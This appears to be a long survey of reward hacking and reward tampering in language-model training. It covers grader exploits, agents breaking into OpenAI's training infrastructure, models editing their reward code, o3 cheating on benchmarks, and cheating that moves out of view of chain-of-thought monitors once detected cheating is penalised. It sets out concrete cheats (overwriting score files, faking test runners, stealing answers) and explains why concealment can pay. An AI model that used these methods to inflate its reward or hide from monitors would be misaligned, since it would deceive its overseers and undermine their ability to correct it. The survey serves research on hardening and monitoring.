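# Hardening AI developers' own infrastructure against models tampering with their reward signals

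## How reward is computed and how a model can tamper with it

AI developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, software called a grader gives each attempt a score, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. This score is the reward signal. A model can raise it by doing the task well, by finding the answer key, or by changing the grader. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the model alters the grader, the grader's inputs or the recorded score.

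Developers respond to tampering mainly with hardening and narrow training. Hardening changes the graders, isolated computers or networks so that an exploit no longer works. Narrow training teaches a model to avoid particular exploits or behaviours that developers have observed. Both became urgent in 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into the infrastructure around their tasks, lost their access and broke in again within days.

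### The training loop

RL for language models uses environments, each made up of a task and its files, tools and grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell environments to them, give a typical example: a software project frozen just before someone fixed a bug, with tests that fail now and should pass after the fix.

Training software copies the project into a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model's actions run. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the steps that follow. A program called a harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file or change a line. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a command, which ends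 the episode (one attempt at one task). The grader then runs the tests, which the model usually cannot see, and returns a score.

Training updates the model by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and each scores 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each attempt an "advantage" of (r − μ)/σ, where r is the attempt's score, μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt passes and 15 fail, μ is 0.0625 and σ is about 0.24, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. A single success on a hard task therefore has a large effect on the update. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every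 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

That formula does not include how an attempt earned its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the one the agent receives and the only one used in training.

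### The machinery around the grader

Few coding tasks run on a single sealed machine, because programs depend on other people's software and a sandbox needs somewhere to get it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says OpenAI gave its sandboxes access to a package server, an internal service that downloaded software from the internet for them. The sandboxes logged in to that server with credentials that many workloads shared, according to OpenAI's longer technical report on the break-ins. Network rules determined which addresses a sandbox could reach. A training system also has logs of what each agent did and an answer store, which holds the hidden tests, expected outputs and reference solutions.

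None of these parts computes a score, but a fault in any of them can change one. If a flaw in the package server lets an agent send its own requests through it, the agent can reach the internet. If someone has published the solution to the task there, the agent can copy it and pass the tests, and a grader that is working correctly will return 1. A leaked credential can give an agent access to the answer store or enough control to change the grader. Logs matter wherever a grader or a monitor reads them to judge how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message records to hide cheating from the automated grader, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

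Tasks can also break by accident. A missing file or a network rule that blocks something the task needs can make the task impossible to pass without cheating, so any reward the model earns on it is for cheating. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training runs, it struggles to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

Infrastructure compromise occurs when an agent gains access to or control over these supporting systems without the developer's authorization. It differs from reward tampering because an agent may compromise a server to steal an answer, to alter a score, or for a purpose unrelated to the score.

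### One coding task, four ways to cheat

For example, a model might be asked to fix a calendar program that miscounts the days between two dates whenever the range includes 29 February. The bug report lists three pairs of dates for which it miscounts. The hidden tests check those three pairs and some others, and the grader writes a 1 into a results file if every test passes and a 0 if any fails. An honest model finds and corrects the faulty leap-year rule.

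A model can get reward dishonestly in at least four ways, which call for different barriers. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, provides evidence on all of them. While building it, the researchers attacked their own graders and recorded which attacks worked. Since the attacks came from the researchers, the results show what a grader would have let through, not how often models cheat.

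Special-casing the tests means writing code that recognises particular inputs and returns the right output for them, without fixing the fault. In the calendar task, the model would list the dates it has seen or can guess, each with its correct answer. This fails on inputs the model cannot anticipate. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks asks for faster encryption code. A program that stored its outputs and returned them when an input was repeated registered a 194-fold speed-up, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

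A model may submit flawless code because it read the expected outputs or copied the real fix from a later version of the project. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, stresses that this is hard to grade because the final patch passes the tests and the fault lies in how the agent obtained it. Better tests would not help. Developers have to keep the model from reaching the answers by removing later versions of the project, blocking network access and running the model's code under an account that cannot read the answer files. In one task, a program that read the expected outputs passed 62 of 133 test cases before Zeng and colleagues restricted the account.

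More crudely, a model can delete the tests that fail, or replace the program that runs them with one that always reports success. In an early version of the benchmark, a planted test runner of this kind passed a whole step. The remedy is to grade in a separate sandbox, with clean copies of the tests and test runner that nothing in the submission can replace.

Finally, the model can overwrite the 0 in the results file with a 1, without changing the calendar code or the tests. This worked against an early grader as well. Zeng and colleagues now shut down the agent's processes before computing the score, and send the score through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

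Of these four, only altering the tests and altering the recorded score are reward tampering. In special-casing and answer theft, the grader runs as designed and correctly records that the submission passed. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding "gaming" of a reward function from their definition of tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), classifies test rewriting and reward tampering as "environment-level" exploits, separate from exploits of a grader's blind spots.

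Software submissions are hard to separate fully from the grader, because the grader has to run a program to test it. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat all submitted code as potentially hostile and rebuild it from source. Developers also can't always cut off network access. In 56 of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the agent can reach nothing on the network except the model itself, but the other 13, which involve moving old programs to newer platforms, keep public internet access. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

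### Cheating in a test and cheating in training

Developers test and train models with much the same software, but cheating does different damage in each case. In a test, it makes the measurement inaccurate. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the records of past tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They distinguish "solution contamination", where a model gets information that gives away the answer, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, they found successful contamination in 0.1% of records and successful gaming in 0.2%. On an internal set of security tasks, gaming reached 4.8%, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman give these figures as lower bounds.

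For a measurement, it does not matter whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, focuses on the evaluator's intent, because a score earned through a loophole misstates the model's ability and puts models that follow the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. The repair is fairly simple in principle, since the test has not changed the model. Someone reads the record, discards the result and runs the test again.

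Tampering during training also changes the model. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored and copied it into its submission. The copy earned positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also reviewed the training runs that produced the model behind most of the 2026 break-ins and found that this kind of cheating had become more frequent as training went on. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls this almost tautological, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, including cheating when it does so. The reinforcement can be fast. In the calendar example, if the leap-year fault is too hard for the model and one attempt in 16 overwrites the results file, that attempt gets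 the whole advantage of 3.9.

Cheating can also affect later models, though more slowly. Barber and Denain report that labs reuse successful attempts as examples for a later model to imitate. If an attempt passed by cheating and nobody noticed, the later model is trained to imitate the cheat.

### Hardening and narrow training

Hardening removes the opportunity to cheat, while narrow training aims to reduce the model's tendency to cheat when it can. In the calendar task, a developer could harden the system by making the results file unwritable, or use narrow training, leaving the file writable and penalising every attempt that writes to it until the model stops.

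Even if the hardening works, a model that has learned to look for a writable results file can keep looking, and the next environment, perhaps from another supplier, may have one. Training on the repaired task discourages the search only if an honest attempt in the group passes, because the failed cheat then gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. If the task is too hard for the model, all 16 attempts score 0, every advantage is zero, and training does not discourage the search.

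Gui offers evidence that models keep looking for leaked answers even when none are available. He gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects in a sandbox with no network, no writable files and no trace of later fixes in the project history. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the machine, mostly on the hardest tasks. His count may be somewhat too high, since its most serious category includes listing the software installed on the machine, which a programmer investigating a build failure might also do. He calls the habit a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. That is a reasonable guess, but he did not observe the training of any of these models.

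A configuration mistake made one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) security tests impossible, and the model under test tried to reach the institute's own infrastructure from an outside service. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less securely built system. Hardening kept the attempt from succeeding but did not affect whether the model would try. AISI suggests that training models not to cheat would be the more fundamental fix, but doubts that it will be easy.

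Even if the narrow training works and the model no longer touches the results file, the file is still writable. A successor trained without the penalty can learn to edit it, and the present model may start editing the tests, which the penalty never covered. The penalty also applies only to cheating that the developer detects. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 256 programming environments with deliberate flaws and compared several remedies. When they penalised attempts that a second model had flagged from the written reasoning and the code, the second model soon caught fewer than 1% of the cheats. On new tasks with the flaws still open, the trained model cheated in 87% of attempts, slightly more than the 83% with no remedy. With a penalty based on what the code did when it ran, cheating on the new tasks fell to zero.

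Their main proposal was a form of hardening that leaves the cheat's reward alone but repairs the environment soon afterwards, so that the same cheat fails next time. Cheating on the fresh, unrepaired tasks also fell to zero with this method, and the model honestly solved 47% of those tasks at least once in eight tries, against 38% with the penalty on running code. Hardening can therefore shape a model's disposition to cheat, if it comes early enough that cheating is never rewarded for long. The model in this experiment did not cheat on these tasks at first. A model that already has the habit, as Gui's seem to have had, is a harder case, and so is one that can find flaws nobody planted.

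Developers can also remove bad tasks, though in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a rule that dropped every task on which it detected cheating had removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55 of 160. The rule also removes the most useful tasks first, because cheating overtakes honest attempts soonest on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed. Developers can also change the instructions to forbid cheating, or to permit it during training so that the model does not learn to break rules, which researchers call inoculation prompting. Forbidding cheating is unreliable. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a plea not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer likely intended.

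Developers can also use a chain-of-thought monitor, a model that reads another model's written reasoning and actions and flags misconduct. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a monitor that relies on the reasoning alone will miss cases. An engineer who receives a flag can repair the environment or halt the run. If the developer instead lowers the reward when the monitor flags misconduct, monitoring becomes narrow training, which rewards the model for hiding its cheating from the monitor.

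## 2016 to 2024: Reward tampering in theory and in the first language-model experiment

Ten years before the break-ins at OpenAI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described how an agent might seize control of its own reward. Some physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, even one as abstract as a board game score. An agent with enough freedom could tamper with that device and give itself a high reward "by fiat". Researchers call this wireheading. Everitt and colleagues compare it to a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that activated it and forgot to eat.

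Amodei and colleagues thought wireheading would be especially hard to prevent. The more complex an agent and its possible strategies, the more likely it is that the agent can exploit some fault in the reward function. Once an agent finds an easy way to get high reward, it "won't be inclined to stop".

Some of their proposals anticipated current practice. They suggested hardening the system through careful engineering, including a sandbox between the agent and its reward signal, though they did not expect this to catch every bug. They also suggested trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that alert the developer when an agent exploits them, but conceded that a capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere. A third proposal, "model lookahead", was to reward an agent for the future states it plans to bring about. This would let the designer penalise an agent for planning to replace its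 reward function, since a penalty would no longer work after the replacement.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues analysed a remedy close to model lookahead in 2019, using a small grid world with one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The user wants the agent to bring diamonds to the goal area and to leave the rocks out. At every time step, a program computes the reward as

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area).

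The settings D and R start at +1 and −1, which matches what the user wants. But each setting has its own square on the grid and flips between +1 and −1 whenever the agent steps on that square.

An agent that only delivers the diamond earns 1 at every later step. If it first steps on the square that changes R to +1, and then delivers the diamond and two rocks, it earns 3 at every step. Under the user's original settings, this outcome is worth 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

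A standard RL agent maximises the total reward it will receive, and the program computes each reward with the settings in force at the time, so the agent prefers the second plan. An action can raise the total by moving rocks and diamonds or by changing the settings, and the agent's objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Everitt and colleagues show this using diagrams with arrows from each action to what it affects. If a path runs from an action through the reward settings to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to tamper. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter conclude in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that most RL algorithms have this incentive, whether they plan with a model of the world or learn directly from the reward at each step.

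An agent with an incentive to tamper with its reward will not necessarily do so. An agent that never steps on the square for R cannot learn what that square does, and in 2019 most agents could not have hacked the software that computed their reward. Everitt and colleagues studied incentives because they wanted to predict what much more capable agents would do.

### Judging plans with today's reward function

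Their remedy, current-reward-function optimization, changes the settings that the agent uses to judge a plan. At each step the agent reads the present settings, simulates where each possible plan would lead, and adds up the rewards that the present settings give to the simulated states. In symbols, a standard agent at time t chooses the plan with the highest sum of R(S_k; Θ_k) over all future steps k, where S_k is the state of the world at step k and Θ_k stands for the reward settings at that step. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_k; Θ_t), with the settings held at their values for time t. This reverses the ranking of the two plans:

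| Plan | Reward per step under the settings in force by then | Reward per step under today's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip R, then deliver the diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |

The modified agent would still score higher if today's settings were different, but no action it takes now can change what they already are.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in a version of the grid world where the agent can change the reward rule by pushing a word across the grid. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper, while the modified agent left the rule alone. The standard agent collected more reward, but the modified agent was much better at collecting diamonds. A developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the wrong agent.

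The designer also has to decide whether the agent should foresee changes to its own reward function. An agent that foresees them will try to prevent them, because they would stop it from working toward its current goal. This protects the reward function from accidents and attackers, but it also gives the agent a reason to resist a developer who wants to correct a mistake. An agent that ignores such changes will accept the correction, but it can also change its reward function by accident. If the shortest way to the diamond crosses the square for R, the agent will walk across it, flip the setting and start collecting rocks.

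### Why the remedy does not carry over to recorded scores

Current-reward-function optimization requires that the agent can find out what reward any imagined state would get without going there, which Everitt and colleagues call query access. In its basic form, it also needs a model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The agent in the grid-world experiment did not need such a model because it learned separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds and used the current rule to choose between them. That is feasible when the designer can list the possible reward functions in advance, which nobody can do for a coding agent with access to a whole computer.

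Even with query access, the remedy covers only changes to the reward function. It does not correct a reward function that was wrong from the start, and it does not stop an agent from fooling an unaltered reward function by gluing a picture in front of its camera. Everitt and colleagues propose separate remedies for such false inputs.

The usual training loop for language models, by contrast, uses only recorded scores. If the model overwrote the results file in the calendar task, no step in the GRPO calculation would work out what the original grader would have returned. Teaching the model to predict its scores and plan with the predictions would not help either. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that learns about reward from the rewards it observes will learn to predict that tampering yields high reward after it sees a few corrupted ones. In the grid world, a few accidental steps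 onto the square for R could be enough.

A developer can come closer to the remedy by scoring the finished files with a clean copy of the grader, as Zeng and colleagues do in their benchmark. The score then comes from the grader as the developer wrote it, but only as long as the model cannot reach the clean copy. Everitt and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on such barriers because they expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most of them.

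### A penalty for tampering in a game world

Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that no action can affect, so they could not show whether trained agents would tamper with it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a three-dimensional game world without this protection. The distance between two blocks encodes the reward, and the agent can push the blocks.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained neural-network agents to collect apples in this world. After training, a standard agent tampered with its reward in 78% of episodes. It averaged 1.0 on the real task, compared with 14.8 for an agent that could not tamper.

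They then tested an early form of narrow training, using a second network trained to recognise tampering. The agent lost reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate passed 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained under the penalty still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. The rise from 78% to 84% means little, because results for standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs. But the penalty failed to prevent tampering, and the agent scored only 1.2 on the real task.

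Uesato and colleagues reasoned that penalizing tampering would be enough if the detector caught every instance, but that any gap gives the agent an incentive to find it. If the detector stops flagging tampering, a developer may believe the agent has stopped when it has only learned to evade detection. Lu and colleagues had the same problem in 2026 with the model they used to flag cheating.

Uesato and colleagues' remedy, decoupled approval, removes the incentive to tamper without having to detect tampering. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose the action it carries out corrupts the feedback by adding 10 to every rating. The extra 10 goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average it doesn't make any action more likely. The corruption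 adds a term to the expected update equal to the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇log π(k), the direction that makes the queried action k more likely, and this second average is always zero.

One agent trained this way tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent with a secure reward, and scored 13.7 on the real task. When the researchers had the supervisor rate the action the agent actually took, tampering rose to 18%.

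The proof assumes that the corruption raises all ratings by the same amount. It fails if an action raises only its own rating, and Uesato and colleagues thought the assumption too strong for many real settings. The supervisor also has to judge an action, including its long-term consequences, without seeing what happens when the agent takes it. In their experiment, a network trained on the true rewards made these judgments. A grader that runs tests on finished code cannot make them for each command a model might type.

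### From flattery to editing the reward code

Language models can read and edit code, so researchers could test them on code much closer to real training software than blocks in a game. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that learns mild forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to.

They trained the model through a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, political sycophancy, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt the series, calls the next environment "tool-use flattery". Anthropic illustrates this sort of dishonesty with a model that gives a user's poem a high rating after noting in its private reasoning that the poem is bad. The next two environments,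 "nudged" and "insubordinate" rubric modification, included a checklist of tasks. In the insubordinate version, the model got a high reward by editing the checklist file to make the user think it had done important research tasks that it had not.

Like Denison and colleagues, the researchers trained the model at each stage of the rebuilt series with expert iteration, a simple form of RL. They collected many attempts at a task, kept those that earned a high reward and trained the model to imitate them. The resulting model then attempted the next task. Since only cheating could earn a high reward, every example the model imitated contained cheating.

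The fifth environment was a test, and the model never trained on it. Anthropic gave the model access to a version of its own code and let it edit the function that calculated its reward. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also altered a file to hide the change.

For comparison, the researchers ran a "helpful-only" model, which they had trained to be helpful but had not put through the series. It made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. The other model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so chance does not explain the difference. Training on flattery and false checklists had led a model to edit its reward, though very rarely.

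### Training against the milder cheating

Denison and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour. They first added ordinary safety training, which rewards a model for responses that a second model rates as helpful, honest and harmless. This did not significantly change the rate of tampering.

They had more success with narrow training. They retrained the model not to be sycophantic, reasoning that a developer who noticed flattery in a real model would probably do the same. The model then edited its reward much less often and covered its tracks less often. Both rates fell whether or not the original series had included the safety training. But the model still tampered significantly more often than the helpful-only model, which never did.

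The correction generalised from flattery to tampering, as the cheating had, but only partly. A developer who checked the retrained model only for flattery would have thought the problem solved. This failure differs from the one in the game world, where the penalty targeted tampering directly and the agent evaded the detector. Here the retraining did not involve the reward code, so any reduction in tampering had to come from generalisation.

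### How far the low rates can be trusted

The experiment was artificial in ways that made tampering more likely. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad where it could plan without oversight. Anthropic made no claim about how often its commercial models at the time would tamper in realistic situations. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that in ordinary training, cheating would probably make up a small fraction of the successful attempts rather than all of them. They also found that some models edited the checklist in a confused effort to be helpful, trying to complete the remaining tasks after being told in the prompt that it was too late.

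When they tried to repeat the experiment with the original training method, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini never tampered with its reward. In two of three runs, it produced so few successful cheats that they stopped training after the second environment. They then changed how they collected training examples. When the model got a low reward, they showed it the reward, asked it to reflect and let it try again, up to five attempts in all. With this change, the trained model edited its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely.

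The same feedback greatly increased checklist editing even without training. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of series in which it could see its reward and try again. Among the other models tested, which included OpenAI's more capable o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. Neither of the two models tested on the reward code edited it with feedback alone. Still, the checklist results suggest that a low first-attempt rate may only mean that a model seldom comes up with the cheat unprompted.

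RL supplies this kind of feedback at scale. Anthropic's final test only measured tampering, so a successful edit never changed the model. If the same task were part of GRPO training, with 16 independent attempts per group and a tampering rate of one in 730, about one group in 46 would contain at least one tampered score. If the other 15 attempts failed, the tampering attempt would get the full advantage of 3.9, and the model would become more likely to tamper again. A long training run would include many such groups. Later evidence of tampering in large-scale training has superseded the low rates measured in 2024.

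## Early and mid 2025: Patching exploits one by one and penalising detected cheating

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model trained with large-scale RL. METR had tested early versions before the release, and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini summarises the results. METR detected attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts. On one task, the model successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. The year before, Anthropic's model had edited its reward in one trial in 730, after training that deliberately rewarded dishonesty. OpenAI had not set out to teach o3 to cheat, though the tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly.

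OpenAI had also seen cheating spread through one of its training runs. Its engineers patched exploits by hand, and its researchers tested what happens when training penalises a model for cheating that a monitor detects.

### How o3 cheated

The task with the 5 successful cases comes from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research problems. The model has to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster. The grader runs a reference solution and the model's solution, checks that the outputs match, and gives a better score for a shorter running time. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 overview, reproduces METR's account of one run. o3 first committed answer theft by writing a program that copied the reference solution's output, which it called a "cheating route" in a code comment. Later it moved to reward tampering, altering the time measurement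 so that it could record any duration it chose.

In another RE-Bench task, the AI must speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the resulting model by more than a small tolerance. A finished reference copy of that model is on the same machine. Copying it takes seconds and gives a perfect match, but skips the training that the AI was supposed to speed up. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, reports that METR found cheating in almost every o3 run on this task.

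The overview reports some reward hacking in 1% to 2% of o3's attempts across RE-Bench and HCAST, a METR benchmark of more general tasks. The much higher rates on these two tasks probably have to do with the model's access to the grading code, which let it see what the grader failed to check. In the replication, o3 remarked that "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", which was true because the grader checked only the running time and the similarity of the two models. Hiding the grader would have made this flaw harder to discover but would not have fixed it.

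The overview suggests that RL itself makes models more likely to cheat, because it rewards persistence, unusual solutions and attention to how a task is scored. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, copied the reference model only after failing several times to speed up the program honestly. It then added random noise to the copy to make it look as if training had taken place.

### Asking the model not to cheat

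Instructions were the easiest remedy to try, but they worked poorly on the fine-tuning task. METR's request not to cheat had made no difference. In the replication, o3 cheated in all 10 runs with the original prompt. Adding a sentence saying that the model could not just copy the reference and had to train its own did not help, and neither did then rewriting the whole prompt with an explicit ban on copying.

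A warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to 3 runs in 10. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few runs, although a single language-model judge decided what counted as cheating. The warning may have worked because it changed what o3 expected to be scored on, while the earlier versions only stated what the designer wanted. o3 went back to cheating when the task was reworded as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning.

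*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* (June 2025) tested more wordings. On a simplified version of the fine-tuning task, o3 proposed to cheat in 98% of runs with the original prompt, and most additions to the prompt made little difference. Results were better in a chess game that the models could access as files on a computer. The opposing engine was too strong to beat honestly, but the models could edit the position or replace the engine.

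| Instruction added to the chess task | o3 cheated or tried to | o3 only planned or hinted at it | o1-preview cheated or tried to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 16% |
| Don't cheat | 12% | 24% | 0% |
| Don't modify the board | 25% | 40% | 4% |
| Don't manipulate the environment | 16% | 39% | 2% |
| Win at all costs | 76% | 22% | 41% |

A plea not to cheat prevented most cheating here, but o3 still tried to cheat in about one run in eight, and those attempts were more decisive and more often successful. The same plea had almost no effect on the fine-tuning task, so a developer cannot assume that wording that works in one environment will work in another.

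The write-up of the chess evaluation speculates that large amounts of automatically graded RL could eventually make a model behave as if every prompt told it to win at all costs. The o3 results are consistent with this, since an explicit instruction to win at all costs raised its cheating rate only from 72% to 76%, while o1-preview's rose from 16% to 41%. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic also trained with RL, never cheated at chess under any of the prompts.

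### Two exploits in a training run

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, a study of cheating during RL. The overview describes the model as OpenAI's most advanced at the time, possibly an early version of o3 or o4-mini. Its tasks resembled the calendar example. The model received a partly finished software project and had to edit it until all the tests passed. In one episode, it got them to pass by replacing a software library, and then 19 other files, with dummy versions.

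ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* reproduces a chart of the cheating that monitors detected during the run. Its two spikes came from exploits that engineers found and patched by hand. The GRPO calculation predicts this kind of rapid growth for an exploit that works against test software shared by many environments, because the exploit earns reward on tasks where honest attempts fail.

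Such patches are a form of hardening, but someone has to notice an exploit first, and until then training keeps reinforcing it.

Baker and colleagues noticed the cheating with the help of a chain-of-thought monitor, which they compared with a monitor that had access only to the model's actions. An edit to a test file may be a legitimate repair, but the reasoning can show that it is cheating, for example if the model has just written that it cannot solve the problem and will make the tests pass anyway. In later tests across 24 environments, reported in OpenAI's system card, monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors limited to actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning generally made misconduct easier to detect.

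This advantage depends on the model reasoning about the cheat in writing. According to the overview, Anthropic found chain-of-thought monitoring insufficient for many reward hacks, possibly because the hacks in its tests were too simple to need written reasoning. If so, monitors should work best on elaborate exploits, which a model has to plan.

### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

The obvious next step for a developer with a good monitor is to withhold reward whenever it detects cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that the penalised model was more capable and better aligned after limited training, but that after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning. The penalty had only slightly reduced the rate of cheating.

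The penalty had mostly changed what the model wrote. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer cheating or by leaving out whatever triggers the monitor. If it cannot solve the task, only the second option keeps the reward. The cheating then continues, and the monitor that had exposed it becomes less useful.

The agents in *REALab* had also learned to evade the detector that penalised them, but that detector was a small network trained to recognise tampering in a game. OpenAI's model evaded a monitor that could read its reasoning, which had been the best available evidence of the model's intentions.

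Penalising detected cheating can teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out even if the model never sets out to deceive anyone. Some attempts in a training run happen to contain less incriminating reasoning than others. If those attempts escape the penalty more often, training makes that way of writing more likely. OpenAI's system card reports that o3 was very poor at controlling its reasoning when users asked it to, with a success rate close to 1% for long reasoning. That offers little reassurance about training, which can change the reasoning gradually without requiring the model to control it on request.

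### Why a penalty favours cheating that goes undetected

The incentive is easy to calculate. Let an undetected cheat earn 1 and a detected one lose p. Let r be the probability of detection and q the probability that honest work succeeds and earns 1. An honest failure earns 0. Cheating then earns (1 − r) − rp on average, and it pays when

(1 − r) − rp > q.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the penalty p is 1 and the model knows two ways to cheat at the calendar task. It can announce in its reasoning that it will overwrite the results file and then do so, which the monitor catches 95% of the time, or it can cheat less conspicuously, which the monitor catches only 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 for the conspicuous cheat and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the other. Without a penalty, both would have earned 1, and training would not have favoured either. With the penalty,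 training discourages the conspicuous cheat, but it favours the other over honest work on any task where honest work succeeds less than 60% of the time.

A single group of 16 attempts can have this effect. Suppose 14 attempts fail honestly and score 0, one cheat is caught and scores −1, and another goes undetected and scores 1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so GRPO gives the undetected cheat an advantage of 2.8, the detected one −2.8, and the honest failures 0. This update trains the model to favour the undetected cheat over the detected one without teaching it anything about solving the task.

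On harder tasks, the monitor has to catch a larger share of cheats. With p = 1, cheating earns more reward on average than honest work whenever the share caught, r, is below (1 − q)/2, where q is the success rate of honest work. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, catching 5% of cheats is enough to remove the advantage of cheating. If honest work succeeds half the time, the monitor has to catch 25%.

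On an impossible task, honest work never earns a reward, so q is 0 and cheating has the higher expected reward whenever the monitor catches less than half of it. A larger penalty can remove that advantage, but p must exceed (1 − r)/r, which is 4 for a cheat that the monitor catches 20% of the time and 99 for one that it catches 1% of the time.

A larger penalty also widens the gap between the two cheats. With p = 4, the less conspicuous cheat averages 0 and the conspicuous one −3.75, so the gap grows from 1.5 to 3.75. There is no longer any pressure to use either cheat on an impossible task, but if the model finds a third method that the monitor almost never catches, that method will earn close to 1.

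Monitors also flag some honest work, which limits how far a developer can raise the penalty. Hochberg shows that on an unsolvable task, no penalty will remove a concealed cheat unless the monitor flags it more often than honest behaviour. In one example, the monitor never flags honest work, but the penalty still has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer cannot calculate the required penalty from the monitor's flags alone, because it depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

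### When the model is unsure whether it can solve the task

Real models often do not know whether a task is impossible. Hochberg's model of RL includes this uncertainty, along with the effort of honest work and the extra effort of concealing a cheat. A penalty makes the agent prefer covert cheating to open cheating when the lower chance of detection outweighs the effort of hiding. Whether it prefers honest work depends on how confident it is that it can solve the task. In one example, the agent cheats covertly on any task it thinks has more than an 8% chance of being unsolvable. An agent that judges difficulty badly will therefore cheat on many tasks it could have solved.

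In the model, a penalty can seem to work at first because concealed cheating starts out rare and takes time to spread. In one simulation, the share of episodes flagged by the training monitor fell about tenfold after the penalty began, but a more sensitive monitor not used in training kept flagging six times as many. Hochberg proposes comparing two monitors in this way to test for concealment, though the test fails if cheating that evades the first monitor also evades the second.

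Hochberg's parameters are also illustrative, and nobody has tested the theory's exact conditions in language-model training. Several experiments have tested parts of the argument, with mixed results for penalties.

### What happens when the penalty or the detector changes

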